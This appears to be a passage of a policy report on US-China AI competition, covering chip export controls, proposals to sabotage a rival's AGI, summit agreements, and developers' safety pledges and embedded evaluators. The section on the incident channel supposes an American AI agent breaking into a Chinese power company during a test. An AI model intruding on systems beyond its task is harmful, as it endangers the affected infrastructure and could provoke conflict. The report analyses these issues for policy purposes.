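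Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose a strategy that depends less on how AGI arrives. They advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled forces. The strategy aims to avoid disaster during the race, rather than to win the race or slow it. In the two-year example, it would reduce both the harm a stronger rival could do and the rival's benefit from attacking first. A country would have less reason to stop its rival from winning the race if it were confident that it could survive the outcome.

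These proposals conflict with one way of reassuring a rival. Mueller's essay describes three ways to prevent an attack: protect the target, threaten to retaliate, or reassure the rival and reward it for restraint. Some advocates of reassurance, including Hendrycks and colleagues, have suggested leaving American AI infrastructure vulnerable so that China would know it could stop a dangerous project. Hardening data centres would remove that reassurance, and Mueller points out that a country cannot maximise both protection and reassuring vulnerability.

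Hardening may also tempt a rival to attack early. If China saw the United States moving its data centres underground over two years, it might conclude that any attack had to come before the work was finished. Gradual dispersal for commercial reasons would probably cause less alarm than a sudden military programme, but it would protect the data centres more slowly. Mueller thinks many resilience measures pose little or no threat to others, which is probably true once they are in place.

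### The CNAS paper and the reaction to it

In August 2026 the debate turned to what the United States should do if China were about to reach AGI first. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is imminent or already exists. It finds that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth, military power or influence without sacrificing too much. It also finds that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities, but that China's AI community is not focused on it the way Silicon Valley is.

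Two of its nine recommendations bear directly on preventive conflict. The first is that the United States should hold a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The second is that the United States should prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. Theft would shorten China's lead without destroying anything. The list also calls for diplomatic channels with China on AI, and it does not recommend an attack.

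In *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, Wilkins (2026) reports that the paper's author, Jacob Stokes, describes how a state that had fallen behind could try to sabotage the leader's AGI by physical infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes adds that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Wilkins presents the paper as a call to prepare for strikes on Chinese data centres and says that it treats AGI as inevitable, but CNAS says in its summary that the paper makes no judgement about whether or when AGI will emerge.

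Stokes also discussed the subject at an online event in early September, according to a Hong Kong newspaper's account relayed by the Chinese news site Guancha (2026) in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心*. He reportedly said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other bodies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such action. By the same account, his paper's options for responding to a surprise Chinese breakthrough include military strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI, even before China has developed it.

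The sharpest criticism in Guancha's article came from William Hartung, an American arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group. He warned that any such strike would risk a war between two nuclear powers, and called it extremely reckless to attack data centres because of what China might do with them in future. Guancha used the word "reckless" in its headline and added that competition in technology is no reason for war. It acknowledged that a think tank's paper is not American policy, but argued that open discussion of strikes worsens the atmosphere. Guancha is a news site, and its commentary was not an official Chinese response.

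Guancha's complaint relates to the fourth variable in Burdette and Demelash's framework, the belief that conflict is inevitable. Chinese officials who read that American experts want to plan for strikes may become more convinced that the United States would attack if it fell behind. They might respond by hiding their data centres, which would make Chinese progress harder to judge and the United States more likely to attack on suspicion. But an exercise could reduce the danger if American officials learned from it how little a strike would achieve or how quickly it could escalate, especially if they learned this before a crisis.

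## What states have done about chips, data centres and models

The United States has tried to slow Chinese AI by restricting chip sales, and it has changed the restrictions several times. American plans to strike Chinese data centres exist only on paper.

### Chip sales on changing terms

The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the controls as growing steadily over the long run, but with many "fits and starts". They are meant to keep Chinese companies from getting the compute they need for frontier models, which have both military and civilian uses. The motive is preventive, since Washington mainly worries about what China could do with the chips later.

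At first, US export rules allowed sales of weaker chips to China. Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* describes how Nvidia designed its H20 to stay within the limits. The Trump administration banned H20 sales to China in April 2025, while it was also raising tariffs on the country, and three months later said it would license them.

In December 2025 Trump offered China a better chip, the H200. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, confirmed in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that it would judge each application individually. According to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026), an independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips first, and applications to ship them to China from other countries still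 face a presumption of denial. Because the chips come from Taiwan, bringing them to the United States for testing lets the government charge a 25% import duty, which CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) describes as an export fee. Chips for American data centres are exempt from the duty, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* explains.

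So there was a negotiated alternative to denial, in which China would get chips and the United States would get a quarter of the price. But CNAS judged the H200 a significant step up from anything China could get at home, and if such chips help China catch up, the money is poor compensation for Washington's loss of relative power.

In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, says that Chinese orders for the H200 have been few because China is trying to build its own chips. A commitment problem on the American side may be part of the reason, because a Chinese developer that planned its data centres around the H200 would depend on a government that had banned and unbanned the H20 within three months. But orders could also be low because Beijing wants to protect Huawei's sales or because the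 fee makes the H200 more expensive.

Chinese companies could also use restricted chips by renting them in other countries. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* listed such third-party computing among the parts of the supply chain still open to China. In November 2026 the United States moved to stop this by requiring data centres anywhere in the world to use chips licensed for the purpose if they provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

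The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions. Domestic politics probably explains the rule's timing better. Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) calls it the first policy response to a scandal over alleged Chinese spying around Nvidia's former chief executive. China calls the allegations groundless. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports divisions within the administration over chip sales, and the bureau's own announcement credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. These divisions make American promises harder to rely on, because Beijing can't tell which faction will set the next terms.

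An owner who rents out chips can switch them off, but a tenant who has finished training a model keeps the weights, and the owner may not know what the tenant trained. A licence could in principle require the owner to monitor the tenant's use of the chips, which would make renting less risky for the US government. The November rule also formally withdrew an unenforced January 2025 control on exports of certain model weights.

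### A truce that either side can end

The United States and China have had more success agreeing to suspend new restrictions. In September 2025 the United States extended its controls to companies owned by firms on its trade blacklist. The following month China announced much wider controls on rare earths. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October, each government suspended its new measure for a year.

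The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the American suspension to 10 January 2027. The wider trade truce expires on the same day, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The truce resembles the repeated game of Abraham and colleagues in that neither side has to trust the other very far, because each would soon notice if shipments stopped and could restore its own controls.

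Vaguer promises have worked less well. In May 2026 China promised to address American concerns about shortages of rare earths. In September, the White House was still describing efforts to return shipments to "appropriate levels", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Without an agreed quantity, it's hard to tell whether China has broken its promise or only been slow to carry it out.

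### Does denial prevent conflict or cause it?

Export controls could make an American attack less likely, because the United States has less to fear from waiting if China's AI grows more slowly. In Chadefaux's theory, a rising state can also avoid war by agreeing to grow more slowly, but China didn't agree to these controls and gets nothing in return.

Beijing may see the controls as making China the declining side. They leave China worse off now and later, without the generous early terms that could keep the peace in the two-year example. The theory therefore implies that the controls strengthen China's motive to attack. That motive is more likely to lead to smuggling, theft or covert sabotage than to open war with a nuclear power.

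Cutting off a government's supply of chips puts it under less immediate pressure to attack than Japan faced when it lost its oil in 1941. The United States froze Japanese assets that July, which soon cut off most of Japan's oil, and Japan attacked in December. Its navy was burning fuel it could not replace, so it had to act soon or lose the ability to act at all. Chips keep working for years, so a government that cannot buy new ones falls behind gradually and has time to find other suppliers or negotiate.

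China has so far responded to American chip controls by restricting rare earth exports, developing its own chips and training models on less compute. Some Chinese companies have also turned to smugglers. There is no public record of a Chinese attack on an American AI project in response, which is mildly reassuring, though the controls are only four years old.

Optimism on both sides may also be keeping the peace. Bessent thinks that China's chip industry is probably many years behind. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said in July that Washington wanted talks on AI because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Both governments may be exaggerating in public, but if each really believes that time favours it, neither has a reason for a preventive attack. Each then also has a reason to wait for better terms, which makes a lasting agreement harder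 to reach.

### Would cutting China off endanger Taiwan?

Some critics of the export controls fear that these restrictions make an attack on Taiwan more attractive. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of Nvidia's most advanced chips. If China can't buy them, it loses less by destroying TSMC's factories or blockading the island. The technology analyst Ben Thompson made this argument in 2025. He proposed letting Chinese companies buy from TSMC while tightening controls on chip-making equipment, so that China would stay dependent on TSMC.

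Suppose Taiwan makes ten units of AI compute a year and sells eight to the United States and two to China, and each buyer also makes one unit at home. An attack that ended Taiwan's production would have two effects. It would cut China's annual supply from three units to one, and it would eliminate the United States' lead in supply, because the American total would fall from nine units to one.

| China's access to Taiwanese chips | American supply | Chinese supply | Yearly supply China loses by attacking | Yearly gap an attack closes |
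|---|---|---|---|---|
| China can buy | 9 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Controls cut China off | 9 | 1 | 0 | 8 |

The controls remove China's direct loss and increase what it could gain relative to the United States. The second effect is more worrying because it gives China a preventive motive that it would not have if it only wanted the chips for itself.

An attack would not remove the American lead, though, because the United States would keep the chips it already had. Suppose the United States starts with 20 units and China with 4. After three years, the totals would be 47 and 7 with controls and no war, or 23 and 7 without Taiwanese production. The attack would cut the American advantage by about half, from almost seven to one to a little over three to one.

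Losing chips would also be a small part of the harm China would suffer in a war over Taiwan. China would risk fighting the United States, losing much of its foreign trade and failing to take the island. The loss of some AI chips would probably not stop a Chinese leader who was willing to accept all of that. China claimed Taiwan long before anyone trained a large AI model, and its government treats the issue as a question of sovereignty. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) gives the Chinese account of the November 2026 summit, in which Xi raised Taiwan separately from AI.

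Selling chips also does not guarantee dependence. China has ordered few H200s although it is allowed to buy them, so Washington can't easily restore the restraint that Thompson wants to preserve. Until recently, the controls had not ended China's dependence either. Most of the chips smuggled into China came from TSMC, and China still buys many less advanced Taiwanese chips.

The argument is strongest for a blockade, which China could begin gradually and end if it went badly. A blockade would do China less harm than an invasion, so losing the chips would make up a larger share of the total harm. Even then, the controls are more likely to have a small influence on China's decision than to determine it. They would become more dangerous if Chinese leaders came to expect that Taiwanese chips would soon give the United States a decisive strategic advantage.

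### Nexperia: taking control of a company

The clearest recent case of a state taking control of a rival's chip company is the Dutch intervention in Nexperia. The company, based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple components for cars and appliances, not AI chips. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to give its economy minister the power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. The ministry said that serious governance failures threatened to remove essential technology from Europe. At the request of Nexperia's own managers, an Amsterdam court then suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and placed almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an administrator.

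China responded within days, banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations on 4 October. Those operations packaged about 70% of the chips the company made in Europe. Carmakers ran short of parts and some cut production. Nexperia's Chinese arm stopped following instructions from the head office in Nijmegen, which in turn stopped sending it silicon wafers. China began to allow civilian exports after Trump and Xi met in South Korea, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November. The court's measures against Zhang stayed in place.

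Before the intervention, the ministry and the company had discussed safeguards that would make Nexperia more independent of its owner. When the court ordered a full investigation in February 2026, it found signs that the company had stopped honouring its agreements with the ministry once it faced American sanctions. If so, a commitment problem explains much of the case, because the Dutch government could obtain promises but Zhang could move equipment and knowledge to China before anyone enforced them. Hidden information made this worse, since the ministry could not be sure how much had already been moved.

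American pressure is another possible explanation. The rule extending the blacklist to subsidiaries appeared in the same week as the Dutch order and would have covered Nexperia, because Wingtech was already on the list. According to court papers, American officials told the Dutch in June that Zhang would probably have to be replaced for Nexperia to get an exemption. The Dutch minister denied acting at Washington's request. Even without a request, the threat of American sanctions could have mattered, because it gave both the owner and the government a reason to act quickly.

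The Dutch government gained authority over the board but not over the factory in Dongguan. Each side held half of a production line that was of little use without the other half, so the seizure destroyed some of the value it was meant to protect. A government that took over an AI developer might face the same problem if the developer's data centres or chip suppliers were in another country.

### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

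On 1 March 2026, at the start of the war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another strike damaged a facility in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, power loss, and water damage from firefighting. It advised customers to move their work to other regions.

Iran was retaliating in a war that had already begun, and the data centres it struck were commercial ones that served banks and other businesses. There is no sign that Iran wanted to stop an AI system from being built. A bargain over compute could not have prevented the strikes, because the two sides weren't fighting over compute. The strikes are therefore evidence of how vulnerable data centres are, but not of how often states would attack one to keep a rival from growing stronger.

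Data centres are quite vulnerable to attack. Cloud companies divide each region into separate zones so that customers can keep working if one fails. This protects against fires and power cuts, which seldom affect several sites together, but an attacker can choose to hit several. The strikes in the Emirates badly disrupted two of Amazon's three zones there at once. A drone also costs far less than a data centre.

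An attacker would probably find a frontier developer harder to stop, because the largest American training sites are thousands of kilometres from any likely enemy, while the Gulf data centres were within reach of a neighbour already at war. The strikes matter more for plans to build AI data centres in the Gulf, because a country that hosts another's compute can become a target in the other's conflicts.

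### The dispute over distillation

Chinese developers can get some of the benefit of American models by distilling them. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Chinese entities in a memo of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. On 8 September 2026, about two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, three American security agencies made a more specific accusation, naming six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

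In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). Developers everywhere do distil models, often their own, and the technique is not illegal in itself. But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competitors, so the dispute is partly about whether Chinese companies broke the terms of their access.

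The effect of blocking distillation depends on how much it has helped Chinese developers. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, Chinese laboratories are weaker on their own than their test scores suggest, and blocking distillation would soon widen the American lead. If the others are right, blocking it would change little. Each side also has a reason to slant its account, since American officials want support for tighter controls and Chinese companies want credit for their own research.

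The two sides could in principle settle the dispute with a licence, under which a Chinese company would pay to train on an American model's outputs. One obstacle is hidden information, because a developer can see the questions it receives but may not know who is asking or why. Another is a commitment problem, because once the buyer has the outputs, it can't return what it has learned and can use them to compete with the seller. A company that expects to get the outputs anyway also has little reason to pay for them. The dispute is therefore easy to explain without assuming that either side fears attack.

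### What the leaders' talks have produced

AI was at first a minor subject in the summits of 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), the American summary of the May meeting in Beijing, doesn't mention AI. It covers aircraft, farm goods and two new boards for trade and investment. The trade board handles only non-sensitive goods, which presumably leaves out advanced AI chips.

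Trump's visit to Beijing seems to have started a process of consultation on AI. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the visit with making the discussion of AI more pragmatic. Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure what the new channels for consultation would achieve. By July, officials were planning AI talks for September, with Bessent leading the American side, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. One consultant expected the two sides to start by defining basic terms such as "frontier model".

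At the September summit in Washington, the governments set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The White House said both sides would call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology in general. This may make later talks harder, because negotiators will need a different name for the systems they most want to limit.

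The US-China channel could prevent some wars. Suppose an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company during a test. Beijing might take this for the start of an attack, and a quick, believable explanation could stop it from striking back. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that the governments hadn't said which incidents the channel would cover or what each would have to tell the other. A government that really was attacking would also use the channel to deny it.

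Before the next summit, in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. The dialogue can therefore do only a limited amount about preventive conflict. Sharing test methods might reduce accidents, but it doesn't show either government how far the other's AI has advanced or limit how fast it advances.

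After Trump and Xi met on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI. In 2024 Xi and President Biden had made a narrower statement, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but the account does not mention a military agreement. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the pledge will work. An outsider would find it very hard to check whether a person or a program had approved an attack, so the pledge does little to reassure a government that doubts the other's word.

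Bessent said the pledge had nothing to do with competition between the two countries. That probably made it easier to agree on, since neither side had to give up any chips or slow any project, but for the same reason it does not address the commitment problem. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem as long as they were both in charge, but a power shift in AI could easily outlast both leaders. They expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, about four weeks before the trade truce runs out.

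## What developers have promised each other and their governments

Developers can bind themselves in ways that states cannot, because courts will enforce their contracts. But competition law restricts the contracts that would do most to slow a race. American law has banned agreements in restraint of trade since 1890, and a deal between two leading developers to delay their next models would risk breaking that ban. A good motive might not make the deal legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. Congress could exempt a safety agreement, and the Defense Production Act already protects some government-approved voluntary agreements.

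A developer that announces a slowdown on its own runs much less legal risk, because it has made no agreement with a competitor. For the same reason, no competitor can sue the developer for changing its mind.

A government can compel companies, but it has trouble binding its successors. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in 2025. A contract with the government offers more protection than an executive order. In 1996 the Supreme Court held the United States liable to savings banks after Congress changed accounting rules that regulators had promised them. But damages would poorly compensate a developer that had lost control of its models.

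### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

Some invented numbers show how such a promise could benefit both developers. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner, a leading developer has a 60% chance of winning, and OpenAI has a 30% chance. If they race, there is a 20% chance of a disaster that leaves the winner with nothing, so the race is worth 48 to the leader and 24 to OpenAI. If OpenAI helps instead, the leader's chance of winning rises to 85% and the risk of disaster falls to 10%. The leader's project is then worth 76.5, compared with a combined 72 if they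 race. Both would gain if OpenAI received between about 32% and 37% of the proceeds.

OpenAI's charter did not provide for a share. Without one, OpenAI would give up 24 in this example, which a charity might accept for the sake of safety but investors probably would not. A contract could secure the share, at least while the leader still had to obey courts, but competition law is harshest on deals like this, in which a company pays a competitor to leave the market. Regulators would have to approve a merger, which might take much of the two years.

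The trigger also depended on hidden information. The other project would know its own prospects best, and OpenAI would judge whether that project was safety-conscious. By late 2025, Brundage's forecast would have put AGI, on some definitions, within two years, but not shown which project had a better-than-even chance of reaching it.

OpenAI later cited the clause as evidence that it would not race. *Planning for AGI and beyond* mentions the clause alongside a cap on investors' returns, which was meant to weaken the incentive to deploy something catastrophically dangerous. OpenAI gave up the cap when it restructured in 2025. Its April 2026 statement of principles leaves out the promise to step aside, according to Euronews (2026). No public record shows that OpenAI ever invoked the clause.

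The commitment problem is one possible explanation, since OpenAI would have had to give up the most just when the promise applied. But OpenAI may also have changed its view of what makes AGI safe. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in April that AGI has a "ring of power" effect that makes people do crazy things, and that the remedy was to share the technology broadly so that nobody held the ring. Someone who believed this would have less reason to help a single project win.

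### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic tied a promise about its own work to safety thresholds. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy said that the company would have to pause training if "our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The table covers the pledge in later versions of the policy.

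| Version | In force from | Pledge to pause | What it says about rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Pause if safety measures fall behind | Restrictions may loosen in an extreme emergency, such as reckless development by a rogue state |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Kept | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Kept | No major change |
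| 3.0 | February 2026 | Dropped | Some safeguards become recommendations for the whole industry |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Not restored | Keeps an appendix of commitments related to competitors |

Anthropic kept some of its promises. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons, so it introduced the stricter safeguards its policy required. Eight days earlier, however, it had excluded some insider threats from the security standard in version 2.2 of the policy. The episode suggests that the policy influenced Anthropic's conduct, but also that the company could change a requirement shortly before having to meet it.

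Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) made a larger change. The company had committed to a security level meant to withstand most operations by the best state hackers, and it now recommends that level for the whole industry instead. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic argued that some of its old commitments, including this one, made sense only if other companies matched them, since it might otherwise fall behind. Anthropic did not lower its existing safeguards. It also promised regular risk reports and said it would match a competitor's safeguards if they were more effective and cost about the same.

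TIME reported that Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leading developer should do nearly the same out of self-interest, so this pledge is easier to believe than an unconditional one. It also restrains Anthropic less, and Anthropic decides whether each condition is met. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) both retain the appendix on competitors.

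Anthropic's stated reasons for easing its safety restrictions were mostly about competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. These reasons fit Tan's model, in which the rival deploys anyway.

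A simpler explanation is that Anthropic may have dropped the rule because it was badly designed, which a company might do even without pressure from rivals. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that more than two years of using the policy had taught it a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. But Anthropic had faced competitors throughout, and the exceptions in versions 1.0 and 2.0 show that it had anticipated at least part of the problem.

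How serious the reversal was depends on what people thought Anthropic had promised. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong discussion, includes an admission that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself "to the mast". A critic replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders consider the commitment broken, and that some now think no laboratory's safety promises are worth anything. If rival developers also distrust these promises, the damage extends beyond Anthropic, because in *Racing to Ruin* this kind of distrust keeps firms racing.

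Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has contained an exception much like the one in Anthropic's version 2.0. Because several developers have such clauses, one careless release could loosen safeguards across the industry without anyone breaking a written promise.

### An accord at the White House

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to pace the development of frontier models. The promises became collective on 29 September, when Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord that included independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists internal monitoring and board oversight among its other terms.

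The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord therefore does little to slow a race. However, an audit could show whether a developer was following its own safety procedures, which would make a later agreement on the pace of development easier to check. The accord also leaves room for federal legislation, which could bind every American developer at once without requiring a deal among them.

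### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The American government buys from the developers it may want to control. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February 2026 to agree, and threatened to label it a supply-chain risk or to compel it under the Defense Production Act.

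Anthropic refused. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. In March, Anthropic sued and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation.

The Pentagon said it had no intention of using Claude for the two purposes Anthropic feared. But it could not credibly promise that later officials would share that intention or that the law would stay the same. Anthropic would also find it hard to check how the military used a model on classified networks. Anthropic likewise could not easily assure the Pentagon that it would never object mid-operation to a use of Claude, when the armed forces might have no replacement ready.

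But OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's deadline, and said it contained similar limits. If the limits were similar, the commitment problem did not rule out a deal. The Pentagon may have trusted OpenAI more, or officials may have wanted to show other suppliers that a company could not dictate terms to the military. Each side may also have expected the other to back down, which would make this a case of private information about resolve. The threats were hard to reconcile, since one implied that Claude was a danger to the supply chain and the other that it was essential to national defence.

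### Early access and the withdrawn models

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

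A government with such powers cannot credibly promise that a voluntary framework will stay voluntary. A developer that submits a model early may give officials the evidence they need to block it, much as a state that admits inspectors may reveal a weakness. A developer also cannot easily promise to hold back a profitable model after a private warning if it expects a competitor to release a similar one the following week.

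The withdrawal may have happened because officials found a specific danger and needed 19 days to deal with it, rather than because they feared Anthropic would become too powerful. Even then, developers would want to know what standard the models had failed to meet, but The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. A developer that doesn't know the rules can't tell whether the government is following them, so the secrecy makes the commitment problem worse.

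*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) examines unreleased models and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei describes this supervision as closer than the public knew and likens it to a secret regulatory regime. Such a regime could restrain American developers, but it would do little to reassure China, which could not see what the NSA had stopped.

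### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted them to confine any later work to a small team that coordinated with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

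VandeHei adds that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies paused. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The agency could have made a request limited to one field and still denied that it was slowing AI in general.

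In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had promptly reported them to the government (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses do not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers, and the companies said the public faced no immediate threat from them. The companies did not announce a pause, but they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and decided not to publish their methods or the exact timelines of their discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both planned to move their own systems to the newer standards by the middle of 2027.

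A pause of this kind would be hard to verify because developers test a model's cryptographic ability before releasing it, and such a test can itself lead to a discovery. The NSA would also have had trouble making a believable promise. It protects American communications but also breaks foreign codes, so a company might wonder whether the agency wanted the weaknesses fixed or kept for its own use. There is no public evidence that this suspicion affected the talks.

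The request also makes sense without a commitment problem. Banks and other users need time to replace vulnerable encryption, and a pause would have left less to steal in the meantime. The companies, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, replied that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Two laboratories independently found weaknesses within a few months, which supports the companies' argument. It also suggests that a pause by both would gain only limited time, unless the Chinese laboratories are much further behind in this field than in others.

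### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators to make promises about pace verifiable. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes his plan to give outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access" so they could check that companies followed their safety commitments. Altman soon made a similar pledge for OpenAI.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started work. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements covering Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the three arrangements whose published terms are clearest.

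| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and length | Six people, no announced end | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| What they see | Internal tools, with access like that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | A handful of models, selected safety tests and past transcripts |
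| What they may publish | Findings, without a company veto | Two reports on methods, conclusions and limits | A report on released models only |
| What the company controls | Redactions within set categories, which it interprets | Redactions, and use of what employees say | Choice of staff, further access and redactions |

The first detailed results from Anthropic show that an evaluator can add information useful to a competitor or government trying to judge how quickly the company is improving. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's private report gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly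 two" would have been more informative.

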